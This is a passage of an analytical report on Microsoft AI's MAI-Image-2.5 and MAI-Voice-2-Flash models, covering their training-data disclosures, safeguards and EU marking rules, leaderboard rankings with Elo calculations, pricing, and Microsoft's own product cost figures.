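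MAI-Voice-2-Flash is missing from Baker's chart, and no other outside blind listening test seems to include it. OpenRouter ranks it against up to 35 other models on 12 fixed prompts. Flash ties for first place on five of them, including a paragraph of about 150 words and a sentence full of abbreviations and units. It comes 24th on a Spanish sentence and 35th of 36 on a prompt about punctuation. OpenRouter does not explain how it scores the clips, but the many ties suggest an automatic check of the words rather than human judgement of the voice.

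Microsoft AI says Flash keeps the natural prosody and sound quality of MAI-Voice-2, but it has not published a listening test comparing the two. For the October generation, it reports that 50.3 percent of 4,000 listeners rated the synthetic voice at least as human-like as a real recording. That figure combines results for MAI-Voice-2.1 and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash, so it would not show any loss of quality in the faster model.

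## Training data and safeguards: what Microsoft discloses

In the July announcement, Microsoft AI says it set out to build models trained on "clean, traceable, enterprise-grade data, without distillation from third-party models". The claim covers all the division's in-house models, including MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Microsoft AI doesn't define "clean", "traceable" or "enterprise-grade". "Traceable" presumably means that Microsoft can tell where each picture or recording came from. "Clean" could mean legally safe, free of harmful material, or just well filtered.

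### Why customers care

If a company's advertisement uses a generated picture that is nearly identical to a photograph in the training data, the photographer may sue the company as well as the model's developer. Customers also lose out if a lawsuit forces the developer to withdraw a model they have built into their software. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* listed freedom from billion-dollar settlements, like Anthropic's over pirated books, among the attractions of MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model Microsoft announced at Build.

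Distillation adds its own legal risks, because AI companies commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and a distilled model may inherit legal problems from the data behind the original. According to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model*, Microsoft's pitch is roughly that, with so much uncertainty over copyright, businesses are better off with models whose data they can trace. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* also makes a technical argument against distillation, that a model trained to imitate another is tied to that model's design choices and adapts badly to new situations.

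### Where the pictures came from

The model card for MAI-Image-2.5-Pro describes the training data only as pictures with detailed captions, covering everyday objects, nature, people and abstract concepts. It links to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026), a form based on an EU template, for more detail. That summary names only the base model. Microsoft last updated it on 31 May, 19 days before the date of Pro's Foundry version, so it would not include any pictures that Microsoft added for Pro in June.

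The base model's training data contains more than a billion images and between a billion and ten trillion tokens of English text. The newest material dates from May 2026.

| Source | What Microsoft discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Bingbot, Microsoft's crawler, collected pictures and their alt text (descriptions in a page's code) from February 2024 to May 2026 | Names of the websites |
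| Public datasets | Text and pictures from Wikipedia | Names of the other datasets |
| Licensed pictures | Agreements with rightsholders or their representatives | Licensors, number of pictures |
| Other private datasets | Pictures and captions from third parties | Suppliers, under confidentiality terms |
| Synthetic data | Captions by AI models, including GPT-4o; pictures rendered with 3D software | Names of the other AI models |
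| User data | None, either from the model or from other Microsoft services | |

Microsoft does not say what share of the pictures came from each source, so licensed pictures could make up most of the billion or a small fraction of it.

The crawled pictures came largely from image hosts, blogs, online shops and, above all, a handful of big social platforms. Microsoft says it skipped paywalled pages, sites on a US government list of piracy markets, and sites that had opted out, for example through robots.txt, a file that sets rules for crawlers. Site owners therefore had to object to keep their pictures out, whereas a licence requires permission first. A photographer who posts on a social platform can't edit its robots.txt file, so the platform has more control over the opt-out than the photographer does.

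This may well be lawful. EU copyright law lets companies mine publicly accessible works unless the rightsholder has reserved that right, and Microsoft designed its opt-out rules around that exception. But "clean" does not mean free of copyrighted material. On the form, Microsoft answers "yes" to whether the data includes anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent. It then refers to the confidential private datasets, although most photographs on the web are also under copyright.

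Microsoft says it removed duplicates and low-quality pictures and used classifiers to remove sensitive content. It refers readers to a later part of the form for details of how it filtered data from the social platforms. That part contains one sentence, in which Microsoft says it follows applicable laws and best practices.

### Captions from GPT-4o

According to the data summary, Microsoft used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to caption about 1,000 images. This also complicates the claim about distillation, because the image model learned from text that GPT-4o wrote, which is distillation from a third-party model in the literal sense.

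That is fewer than one image in every million. Captions also teach something different from pictures. If GPT-4o describes a photograph as "a tabby cat asleep on a red sofa", the image model learns which words go with the photograph, but it learns how cats look from the photograph itself. A model trained on pictures from GPT-Image-2 would copy how OpenAI's model draws, but nothing in the summary suggests that Microsoft used such pictures.

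The captioning models that Microsoft doesn't name matter more than GPT-4o, which it gives only as an example. Microsoft calls its use of automatic captioning "extensive" and lists synthetic captions as a main part of the training text. It says the models were open-source or "Microsoft licensed", which could include other OpenAI models. If most of the captions came from other companies' models, "without distillation" would be true only in the narrow sense of not copying those models' images.

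Even the figure of 1,000 may be out of date. The summary mentions synthetic data "used in training 2", apparently a leftover from the form for MAI-Image-2, so Microsoft may have carried over the GPT-4o example from the older model.

The 3D renderings do not raise this problem. Microsoft rendered billboards and other objects with words on them to improve the model's spelling, which may partly explain the base model's better scores for text.

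### The dispute over "licensed"

The main public dispute over Microsoft's data claims concerns MAI-Thinking-1, not the image or voice models. On 2 June Microsoft said it had trained that model on "commercially licensed" data. The software developer Willison (2026) at first wondered whether Microsoft had built the first generally useful coding models without an unlicensed copy of the web. But according to the model's technical paper, Microsoft had crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages and kept 794 billion, then added 24.2 billion from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Willison concluded that the model had "the same licensing problems as all of the other major LLMs". ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's First Reasoning Model Arrives With a Provenance Pitch* also pointed out the gap between the marketing and the paper, which describes the data as "publicly available and licensed".

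Microsoft's wording has since changed. The launch page for MAI-Thinking-1 has a sentence almost identical to the one Willison quoted, but with "traceable" in place of "commercially licensed". In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) originally wrote that Microsoft AI had built all seven June models "with zero distillation". In the 8 June version, he instead called the datasets behind them "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade" and left in a promise not to distil from other labs. He also narrowed "We train from scratch" to "We train our reasoning models from scratch".

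The retreat was only partial, since both versions also say that Microsoft AI's datasets are "appropriately licensed". The July announcement doesn't mention licences, which makes it easier to defend. A company can trace a photograph to a social platform without having a licence for it.

### What outsiders can check

As a signatory of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Microsoft has to publish information about its crawlers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the information should let rightsholders find out which crawlers a company uses and how they handle robots.txt. Microsoft names Bingbot, but Bingbot also collects pages for the Bing search engine, so a website owner who finds it in the server logs can't tell whether Microsoft used the site's pictures for training.

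The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades such summaries. Its *MAI-Image-2* (2026) gave the summary for that earlier model 70 percent for transparency (a C+) and 46 percent for usefulness (a D+). The section on web crawling scored 80 percent for transparency but only 40 percent for usefulness. The lab judged the summary rather than the data, and it did not grade the summary for MAI-Image-2.5. The newer summary has similar gaps, though. It lists no website names and includes almost nothing on the removal of illegal content.

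A searchable index of the crawled web addresses would let photographers look for their work. To address distillation, Microsoft would need to name every captioning model and say how many captions each produced. An independent auditor could check both under a confidentiality agreement, which would also protect the private suppliers. Without any of this, outsiders can only prompt the model and look for near-copies of known pictures. A match would be strong evidence that a picture was in the training data, but failing to find one would be weak evidence that it wasn't.

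There is no such form for the voice models, and neither the card for MAI-Voice-2 nor the Foundry entry for MAI-Voice-2-Flash gives the sources of the training recordings, the number of hours, the licences or a cut-off date. Microsoft says it holds full commercial rights to the ready-made voices of MAI-Voice-2, and Microsoft AI calls the voices in Flash's library "licensed". These statements cover the voices that customers can choose from. A speech model normally also learns from recordings of many other people, and for those Microsoft offers only the July claim.

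### How Microsoft limits harmful images

Microsoft AI says its alignment objective for MAI-Image-2.5-Pro is to reduce harmful or inappropriate images, such as violent, gory or sexual ones, "even when requested by a user". The company filters the training data so that the model has fewer harmful examples to learn from. Another filter checks the user's prompt and can block it. A third checks the finished image, which helps when an innocent-sounding prompt produces something harmful.

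The filters are outside the model, so the protection depends partly on how a customer configures the software. In its June guide, which predates Pro, Microsoft told developers to add safeguards suited to their own use because no generative model is immune to adversarial prompts.

The objective is also narrower than the list of risks in the same card, which includes pictures of public figures and copies of trademarked or otherwise protected material. Microsoft AI forbids using Pro to deceive people or impersonate real individuals, but an edit can be deceptive without being violent or sexual. In June Microsoft AI advertised the base model's ability to keep a face recognisable through changes of pose, expression and viewpoint. That ability can be used to retouch a portrait or to put a real person into a scene that never happened, and a filter that screens only for gore and nudity would let the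 second kind of edit through.

Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, tested Pro before and after the company added protections. With help from specialists in different kinds of harm, the testers tried methods ranging from plain requests to advanced attacks. They reported what got through, the developers fixed it, and the testers tried again.

Microsoft AI publishes no results from these tests. A useful report would give the number of attacks, the kinds of harm, and the success rate before and after the fixes. Readers would also need to know whether the second phase used new attacks, because developers can block the old ones without making the system much safer against others. They would also need the share of harmless requests that the filters refuse, because a filter can stop every attack by blocking all requests.

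The Pro card's safety section is almost word for word the same as the one in Microsoft AI's card for the base model, so readers cannot tell what the testers did specifically for Pro. The Pro card also lists the model's training as ongoing, so it is unclear whether the red team tested the version that customers later used. Microsoft's documents for Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash cite no outside safety test of either model.

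### Consent for cloned voices

Many people have enough recorded speech online for MAI-Voice-2-Flash to clone their voices. Criminals could use a cloned voice to call the person's relatives and ask for money.

Microsoft's main safeguard for voice cloning is restricting who can use it. To clone a voice with MAI-Voice-2, customers must first pass a Microsoft review. They then upload a voice sample and a recording of the speaker giving consent. The service uses both to create a voice profile, which customers need to generate speech in that voice. For Flash, Microsoft AI promises cloning of "any consented voice", and OpenRouter lists the same two conditions, Microsoft's approval and the speaker's consent.

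Microsoft AI goes further in its launch post for MAI-Voice-2, saying that the system itself enforces consent and that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible". That claim is too strong, because the model can technically copy any voice and preventing unlicensed cloning depends on the checks around it. A dishonest customer who passed the review could submit a consent statement made with another company's cloning software. Microsoft may compare the two recordings to confirm they come from the same person, but a good fake might pass that check too. The review and consent statement should still deter casual misuse, and they give Microsoft a record of who created each voice.

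Neither the MAI-Voice-2 card nor the Foundry entry for Flash mentions an audio watermark, though Microsoft could add one elsewhere in its speech service.

### Marking pictures and speech as AI-generated

Developers can mark generated media in two main ways. One is to attach a digitally signed record of the file's origin and later edits. The most common standard is Content Credentials, from the industry coalition C2PA. The signature exposes tampering, but a screenshot won't include the record. The other way is to hide a watermark in the pixels or sound. The watermark can survive copying, but reading it usually requires the developer's own detection software.

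Microsoft uses both, but its practice varies by product. Microsoft says in its Foundry documentation that all images from Azure OpenAI, the part of the service that offers OpenAI's models, carry Content Credentials. It doesn't say this about MAI images in its June guide to those models, where it only tells customers to disclose that their pictures are AI-generated. In Microsoft 365, which includes PowerPoint, Microsoft always adds information to the metadata of AI-generated images, video and audio, and users can turn on a visible watermark for images.

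Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* reports that an image made with Copilot had Content Credentials and an identifier hidden in its pixels. In a test on a 512-by-512-pixel picture, adding the identifier changed about 74 percent of the pixels, though the changes were invisible to the eye. The article doesn't name the model that made the Copilot image, so the findings may not apply to Pro.

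Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Microsoft AI gives 23 July as Pro's EU release date, ten days before the requirement took effect, so Pro qualified for the grace period. Microsoft placed MAI-Image-2.6 on the EU market on 4 September, according to its *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026), so that model did not qualify.

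The grace period is now over. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for unmarked output as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A ban on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent began the day the grace period ended, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent. Pro can edit photographs of real people, so its filter for sexual content now matters legally as well as ethically. Microsoft's June and July documents don't describe how it marks output from Pro or MAI-Voice-2-Flash in Foundry, but they predate the deadline by months, so they don't show whether it complied.

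Customers may have duties of their own, because the marking rule applies to providers of AI systems and a company that builds an advertising tool on Pro may count as that tool's provider. The Act exempts standard editing that doesn't substantially change the original, so removing a speck of dust probably needs no mark, but adding a person does. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission has published compliance guidelines and a voluntary code of practice on marking.

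Metadata does not help people on the telephone, because they hear the audio but never receive a file. Another part of Article 50 is more useful for call centres. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, it requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The more natural MAI-Voice-2-Flash sounds, the harder it is for a company to argue that this is obvious to callers.

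## Blind comparisons and list prices of the image models

Microsoft AI published no leaderboard score for MAI-Image-2.5-Pro when it released the model, so the best evidence of its quality comes from outside the company. Arena and Artificial Analysis run well-known rankings of image models. Both show people two pictures without naming the models that made them, ask which is better, and convert the votes into Elo scores. Pro entered Artificial Analysis' image-editing ranking in first place in August 2026. By the end of September it was ninth, just below the base MAI-Image-2.5, which costs less than half as much.

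### How votes become scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, or uploads a picture with an instruction to change it, and gets two anonymous results. The visitor can pick one, call it a tie or mark both as poor. On the image-editing leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 12 May, each of the top five models had between about 50,000 and 518,000 votes.

Artificial Analysis used to work in much the same way. In June, its *Text to Image Leaderboard* still ranked models by website visitors' votes. By 29 September the company had switched to a panel recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Its *Image Editing Leaderboard* from that date combines the panel's votes with public votes cast before 1 January 2026.

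Panel members judge pictures made from preset prompts. According to Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the prompts cover ten uses in equal proportion, including advertising, film and interface design. The editing prompts also cover seven kinds of change, such as relighting a scene or correcting text. Panel members see short hints about what to look for, and they can vote only after spending a minimum time on each picture. Each model makes one picture per prompt, normally at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and with its default settings.

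Both organisations use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives every competitor one number for its strength. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that people prefer model A to model B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. Artificial Analysis says it reports results "on an Elo scale" but doesn't state the divisor. Any percentage calculated from its scores therefore depends on assuming the conventional divisor of 400.

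Artificial Analysis fits all the votes at once, choosing the scores that make the actual votes most probable, whereas chess federations adjust a player's rating after each game or tournament. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with model B, and B wins 60 of 100 with model C. Each gap is about 70 points, so A leads C by about 141, and the formula predicts that people would choose A over C 69 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared them. If voters do compare A with C and the result is different, the fitted scores are a compromise between the results. New competitors can therefore shift an old model's score slightly, even if voters' opinions of it haven't changed.

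Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so Artificial Analysis fixes the score of one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1000. Arena uses its own scale, so a score of 1100 on one site can't be compared with 1100 on the other.

### From first place to ninth

24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.5-Pro hits No. 1 in image editing* (2026) reproduces Artificial Analysis's 19 August announcement of Pro's first results. Pro ranked first in editing and seventh in text-to-image, the ranking for pictures made from a written prompt alone. 24/7 Wall St. reported that a preview of MAI-Image-2.6 took the editing lead on 25 August, so Pro held it for at most six days. OpenAI then released GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and GPT Image 2.5 Flare on 8 September. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, took Sunburst to be the stronger of the two.

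The table gives positions on the editing board and the *Text to Image Leaderboard* as of 29 September. "High" and "max" are quality settings. Prices are for 1,000 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| Model | Editing | Text-to-image | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | 1181 (1st) | 1195 (1st) | $210.7 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare (max) | 1162 (2nd) | 1189 (2nd) | $210.7 |
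| MAI-Image-2.6 | 1135 (3rd) | 1148 (5th) | $38.9 |
| MAI-Image-2.6-Flash | 1125 (4th) | 1105 (8th) | $19.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 (high) | 1122 (5th) | 1171 (3rd) | $211.0 |
| Muse Image (Meta) | 1117 (6th) | 1112 (7th) | $10.0 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 1113 (7th) | 1103 (10th) | $48.1 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 1108 (8th) | 1124 (6th) | $67.0 |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | 1107 (9th) | 1099 (12th) | $108.5 |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | 1089 (14th) | 1033 (19th) | $20.0 |

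Newer models can account for Pro's entire fall in text-to-image, since it would still be seventh without the five that joined the board after its debut and now rank above it. Those five, out of eleven models above Pro, are the two from OpenAI, the two MAI-Image-2.6 models and xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0.

Newcomers only partly explain Pro's rank in editing. They make up four of the eight models above it, so without them Pro would be fifth, not first. The other four (GPT-Image-2, Muse Image, the base MAI-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana 2) all came out before Pro, which presumably started ahead of them and then lost its lead.

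More votes could have moved Pro below the four older models. A new model's first score rests on relatively few comparisons, and a model that enters at the top has often had some luck. Those four models were only 1 to 15 points ahead of Pro in September, so a modest correction would be enough.

The change of voters is another possible cause. Pro came out in July 2026, so none of the public votes that still counted in September could have been for Pro, and all 14,059 of its votes must have come from the panel. If its August score included votes from website visitors, Artificial Analysis had stopped counting them by September.

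Another model fell much further over the same summer. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was new to the text-to-image board in June, when it tied with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 at 1265. In September it was 28th. Scores generally came down because the scale had moved, but HiDream's fell by 245 points, 85 more than GPT Image 1.5's. HiDream's early score may have been lucky, or the panel may have different tastes from the website's visitors. New rivals account for about half of Pro's fall in editing. The rest has the same two possible explanations, and the published scores don't separate them.

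Pro has probably left the top ten since. Stronger models from both Microsoft and OpenAI joined the editing board in October and November.

### Pro against the base model

The base model's 6-point lead over Pro in editing means very little. By the formula, people would choose the base model's edit over Pro's in about 50.9 percent of comparisons.

Even that small difference may not be real. Artificial Analysis gives each score a 95 percent confidence interval of ±8 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is about ±11 points, so Pro could easily be the better editor. The company adds that its intervals may be slightly too narrow, because it treats every vote as independent even though one evaluator casts many of them. In text-to-image, the base model leads again, by 4 points, which is also too small a difference to matter.

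The result is still poor for a model that Microsoft AI sells as its highest-fidelity one. With roughly 14,000 votes in each ranking, a large advantage over the base model would have shown up. Pro may be better at some kinds of work, such as small lettering, without that showing in an average over ten uses. The test pictures are as large as Pro can make them, but evaluators viewing them on a screen may miss fine detail that would matter in print.

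Arena can't settle the question because its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which records each new model, had no entry for MAI-Image-2.5-Pro or MAI-Image-2.5-Flash as of 26 October. It does have entries for MAI-Image-2.5 and MAI-Image-2.6.

### Is Microsoft's model better than GPT-Image-2?

Suleyman presents the MAI image models as better than their rivals as well as cheaper. According to IT之家, he announced in October that MAI-Image had again beaten Google, Meta, xAI and GPT Image 2.5 Flare at editing, but that claim was about a preview of MAI-Image-2.7. These leaderboards do not support a claim that the 2.5 family has higher quality than GPT-Image-2.

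The models are close in editing. People would prefer GPT-Image-2 at its high setting to the base MAI-Image-2.5 about 51 percent of the time, to Pro about 52 percent and to Flash about 55 percent. The gap with the base model is within the margin of error. The gaps with Pro (15 rating points) and Flash (33) are probably real, though a user might need dozens of edits to notice the gap with Pro.

OpenAI's model is clearly ahead at making pictures from scratch. People would choose it over either the base model or Pro about 60 percent of the time, and over Flash about 69 percent. "Nearly as good at editing" is a fair description of MAI-Image-2.5, but a customer who mostly generates new pictures would see a difference.

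These comparisons use GPT-Image-2's most expensive setting, but the order was the same in Arena's text-to-image ranking, which lists GPT-Image-2 at its medium setting. The base MAI-Image-2.5 entered that ranking in third place on 26 May, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026). The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 pulls even with Google's Nano Banana 2 on benchmarks* called it "a clear step behind" OpenAI's model. A week later MAI-Image-2.5 came second in editing, and Microsoft AI named GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro among the models it had passed, but not GPT-Image-2.

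MAI-Image-2.6 was the first Microsoft model with a good case for being better than GPT-Image-2, but only at editing. On 29 September it led by 13 points in editing, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 52 percent against GPT-Image-2. It was still 23 points behind in text-to-image.

### What a thousand pictures cost

Artificial Analysis' prices for the MAI models follow from Microsoft's token prices if a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels uses 1,024 output tokens:

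price per 1,000 pictures = 1,000 × tokens per picture × price per million tokens / 1,000,000

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Calculation | Price per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | $106 | 1.024 × 106 | $108.5 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | $47 | 1.024 × 47 | $48.1 |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | $19.50 | 1.024 × 19.5 | $20.0 |

The same token count per picture also gives the board's listed prices for the later models. Microsoft charges $38 per million output tokens for MAI-Image-2.6 and $19 for its Flash variant, which comes to $38.9 and $19.5 per thousand pictures.

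Edits cost a little more, because Microsoft also bills for the source picture. Microsoft AI charges $8 per million image input tokens for Pro and the base model, and $1.75 for Flash. If a source picture also counts as 1,024 tokens, it adds about $8 per thousand edits with Pro or the base model. The total for a thousand edits is then roughly $117 with Pro, $56 with the base model and $22 with Flash. A 100-token text prompt, at $5 per million tokens, adds 50 cents per thousand pictures.

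OpenAI charges about $30 per million image output tokens for GPT-Image-2, less than the token price of Pro or the base model. But at the high setting, GPT-Image-2 costs $211 per thousand pictures, which works out at about 7,000 tokens each, nearly seven times as many as a MAI model uses. A picture at this setting therefore costs about twice as much as one from Pro and more than four times as much as one from the base model.

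GPT-Image-2 costs about $53 per thousand pictures at medium quality, where each picture uses roughly 1,800 tokens. This is probably the more relevant price for many customers, and Microsoft AI used the medium setting as the baseline when it advertised the speed of MAI-Image-2.6-Flash. Compared with GPT-Image-2 at high quality, the base MAI-Image-2.5 saves a developer 77 percent, Flash 91 percent and Pro 49 percent. Compared with medium quality, the base model saves only about 9 percent and Flash 62 percent, while Pro costs twice as much. The 84 percent saving that Microsoft reports for PowerPoint is a reduction in its own GPU cost, not in the price developers pay.

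Pro is hard to justify on these numbers. Two pictures from the base model cost 9.6 cents, less than the 10.9 cents for one from Pro. If the two models are equally good, as the votes suggest, the better of two base pictures would beat a single Pro picture about two times in three. Someone has to choose between the two, but a designer working on an important image would normally want alternatives anyway. Pro makes sense only for customers who have tried both models and found that Pro does better on their own work.

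Meta's Muse Image costs $10 per thousand images, half as much as MAI-Image-2.5-Flash, and on 29 September it ranked above all three MAI-Image-2.5 variants in both tables.

### The models that came next

Microsoft improved its image models quickly after July, and the newer ones were cheaper. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain over the base MAI-Image-2.5 of 79 points in text-to-image and 91 points for text rendering. On Artificial Analysis, the overall gap between the same two models was 45 points in September. A gain of 79 points means that people prefer the new model 61 percent of the time, and a gain of 45 means they prefer it 56 percent of the time. Both sites show an improvement, but its size differs because they have different voters and prompts.

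On 4 September, MAI-Image-2.6 ranked second in both of Arena's main image rankings. On Artificial Analysis, it ranked second in text-to-image and first in editing. OpenAI's Sunburst and Flare arrived four days later and took the top two places in both of Artificial Analysis' rankings.

Microsoft's next model, MAI-Image-2.7-Preview, reached second place in editing on 27 October with a score of 1193, behind Sunburst. IT之家 reported that it had improved on MAI-Image-2.6 in all ten uses and all seven kinds of edit. Its largest lead over the next-best model was 24 points, in changes of scene and style.

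The finished MAI-Image-2.7 took first place in November. 杨 gives its score on 16 November as 1215, 4 points ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst (max). The two were nearly tied, since a 4-point lead predicts that people will prefer the leading model in 50.6 percent of comparisons. MAI-Image-2.7 has a clearer advantage in price. It costs about $35 per thousand pictures, which Microsoft says is a fifth of the price of its OpenAI rival, and the Flash variant costs about $10.

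Microsoft AI also reports that MAI-Image-2.7 launched 65 points above MAI-Image-2.6 in editing. That would put MAI-Image-2.6 at about 1150, although it scored 1135 in September. By late October, Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its method, with stricter rules on which votes and models count, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly. Gaps between models are safer to compare. MAI-Image-2.6 was 28 points ahead of MAI-Image-2.5-Pro in September, and if that gap has held, MAI-Image-2.7 is now about 93 points ahead of Pro. People would then prefer its edits to Pro's about 63 percent of the time, and it costs a third as much.

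### What the votes miss

A vote shows which picture an evaluator preferred, but doesn't establish that the picture is correct. Artificial Analysis includes diagrams, charts and real landmarks among its prompts, and gives evaluators hints about what to look for. But an evaluator who doesn't know the anatomy of the heart may well choose the better-looking diagram even if it has a valve in the wrong place.

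Voters also don't see a company's brand rules, which may require an exact shade of blue, a minimum space around the logo and a particular typeface. They would have no reason to mark down a beautiful advertisement in a slightly different blue, even though the company couldn't use it.

Artificial Analysis' editing test pairs one source picture with one instruction, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over a series of edits. A model that slightly alters a face every time could win single comparisons and still be useless by the tenth edit. The prompts are all in English and don't include a customer's own slides, product photographs or templates. Good results on this test are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a model will work in PowerPoint.

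HKU Business School's *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released* criticised rankings that rely on algorithms, AI judges or model arenas as prone to bias, and named Artificial Analysis among them. The school's own evaluation included DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, a model from January 2025, so the criticism probably predates the recruited panel. Artificial Analysis now screens its evaluators, replaces prompts every month so developers can't tune their models to them, and says it takes no money from providers for listings or good results.

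*GenArena* (2026) found in experiments that AI models judge pictures more consistently when they compare two than when they score each one separately. This supports comparing pictures in pairs, but it is only suggestive about human judges.

In May, Arena reported two biases in its own data. Voters in one type of text comparison favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms to its calculation to correct for both. It listed text, vision, search and document models as corrected, but not image generators.

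Early Arena scores can also mislead. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reported that GPT-Image-2 led by more than 240 points shortly after its launch in April, the largest lead in the ranking's history. On 5 May Arena updated the score to reflect its "full user base", which implies that the first votes came from a narrower group.

The way Artificial Analysis retires prompts probably makes the gaps between models look larger than they are in ordinary use. Each month it flags for retirement the prompts on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. This makes the test more sensitive, but it also removes tasks that the models do equally well. A customer who mostly needs such tasks done would notice less difference than the scores suggest and have even less reason to pay for Pro.

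Customers can run a blind test on their own material. A test of 200 comparisons has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so it can detect a 60 percent preference but not a 51 percent one. Measuring a preference to within one point takes about 9,600 comparisons, which few companies would run. If a company finds no clear winner across 200 of its own jobs, it can reasonably choose on price.

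## Microsoft's figures from its own products

Microsoft can test its models on a larger scale than any customer can, because people edit slides and photographs in its software every day. In July it published results from three products. It reported GPU costs up to 84 percent lower in PowerPoint and up to 89 percent lower in Dynamics 365 Contact Center, its software for running call centres. In OneDrive, its file storage service, people saved more of their edited pictures and the slowest edits took less time. None of these results is for MAI-Image-2.5-Pro. The news report *Microsoft launches new in-house AI models* also pointed out that the results come from Microsoft alone, which chose what to publish.

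### Which model runs in which product

Microsoft has given two different accounts of which image model it uses in Bing Image Creator, PowerPoint and OneDrive. On 23 July, Microsoft AI named the base model, MAI-Image-2.5. Six days later, *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (Suleyman, 2026) named the cheaper MAI-Image-2.5-Flash and credited it with the same savings.

| Product | Model named on 23 July | Model named on 29 July | Published result |
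|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | None |
| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | GPU cost up to 84% lower than with GPT-Image-2 |
| OneDrive | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Save rate up 26%, P95 latency down about 25%, 2.5 times greater efficiency |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | GPU cost up to 89% lower |
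| Azure Voice Live | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Not mentioned | None |

There is no sign of a correction. On 6 December Microsoft AI's announcement still named the base model.

"MAI-Image-2.5" is also the name of the whole family, so Microsoft AI may have used it loosely in July to mean Flash. Or Microsoft may have started with the base model and switched later. In June Microsoft AI said the base model was live in PowerPoint and on its way to OneDrive. But a switch in the last week of July is unlikely, because the two posts give the same measurements and a different model would have produced different ones.

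The best outside evidence of which model Microsoft used is for PowerPoint. Office Watch's *PowerPoint AI Images Tested* lists only one Microsoft model in the program's image menu, MAI-Image-2.5-Flash. The article cites the 84 percent figure, so it probably describes the menu as it was after the July announcement. Flash is therefore the more likely source of the PowerPoint saving. For Bing Image Creator and OneDrive, the only evidence for Flash is Suleyman's post.

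Neither Microsoft AI nor Suleyman says that any of these products use MAI-Image-2.5-Pro. Thurrott does, but later in the same article also names MAI-Image-2.5 as the model used in PowerPoint and OneDrive.

These mix-ups matter because the variants differ so much in price. A developer who believed that Pro had produced the 84 percent saving might choose it to save money, but would pay more than five times as much per output token as for Flash. The variants also differ in quality. In Artificial Analysis' September votes on editing, GPT-Image-2 was barely ahead of the base model and somewhat further ahead of Flash. Microsoft therefore gave up almost no quality if the saving came from the base model, but accepted slightly weaker edits if it came from Flash.

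These products may also use other companies' models. In July 2026, Microsoft AI described Bing Image Creator as "100% in-house by default", which would be accurate even if people could still choose OpenAI models from the site's menu. In November 2025, the menu offered two OpenAI models beside Microsoft's first image model, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025).

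Microsoft's roadmap entry *PowerPoint* (2026) announced in May that PowerPoint users could choose between OpenAI's GPT Image, Microsoft's MAI-Image and Black Forest Labs' Flux. According to Office Watch, only people with a commercial Copilot subscription have this choice. Microsoft saves money only on requests that go to its own model. If that model handled half of all edits, and each cost 84 percent less, the total cost of editing would fall by 42 percent.

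### The 84 percent saving in PowerPoint

A saving of 84 percent means that work which used to cost $100 in GPU time now costs $16. The ratio between the old cost and the new one is:

1 / (1 − 0.84) = 6.25

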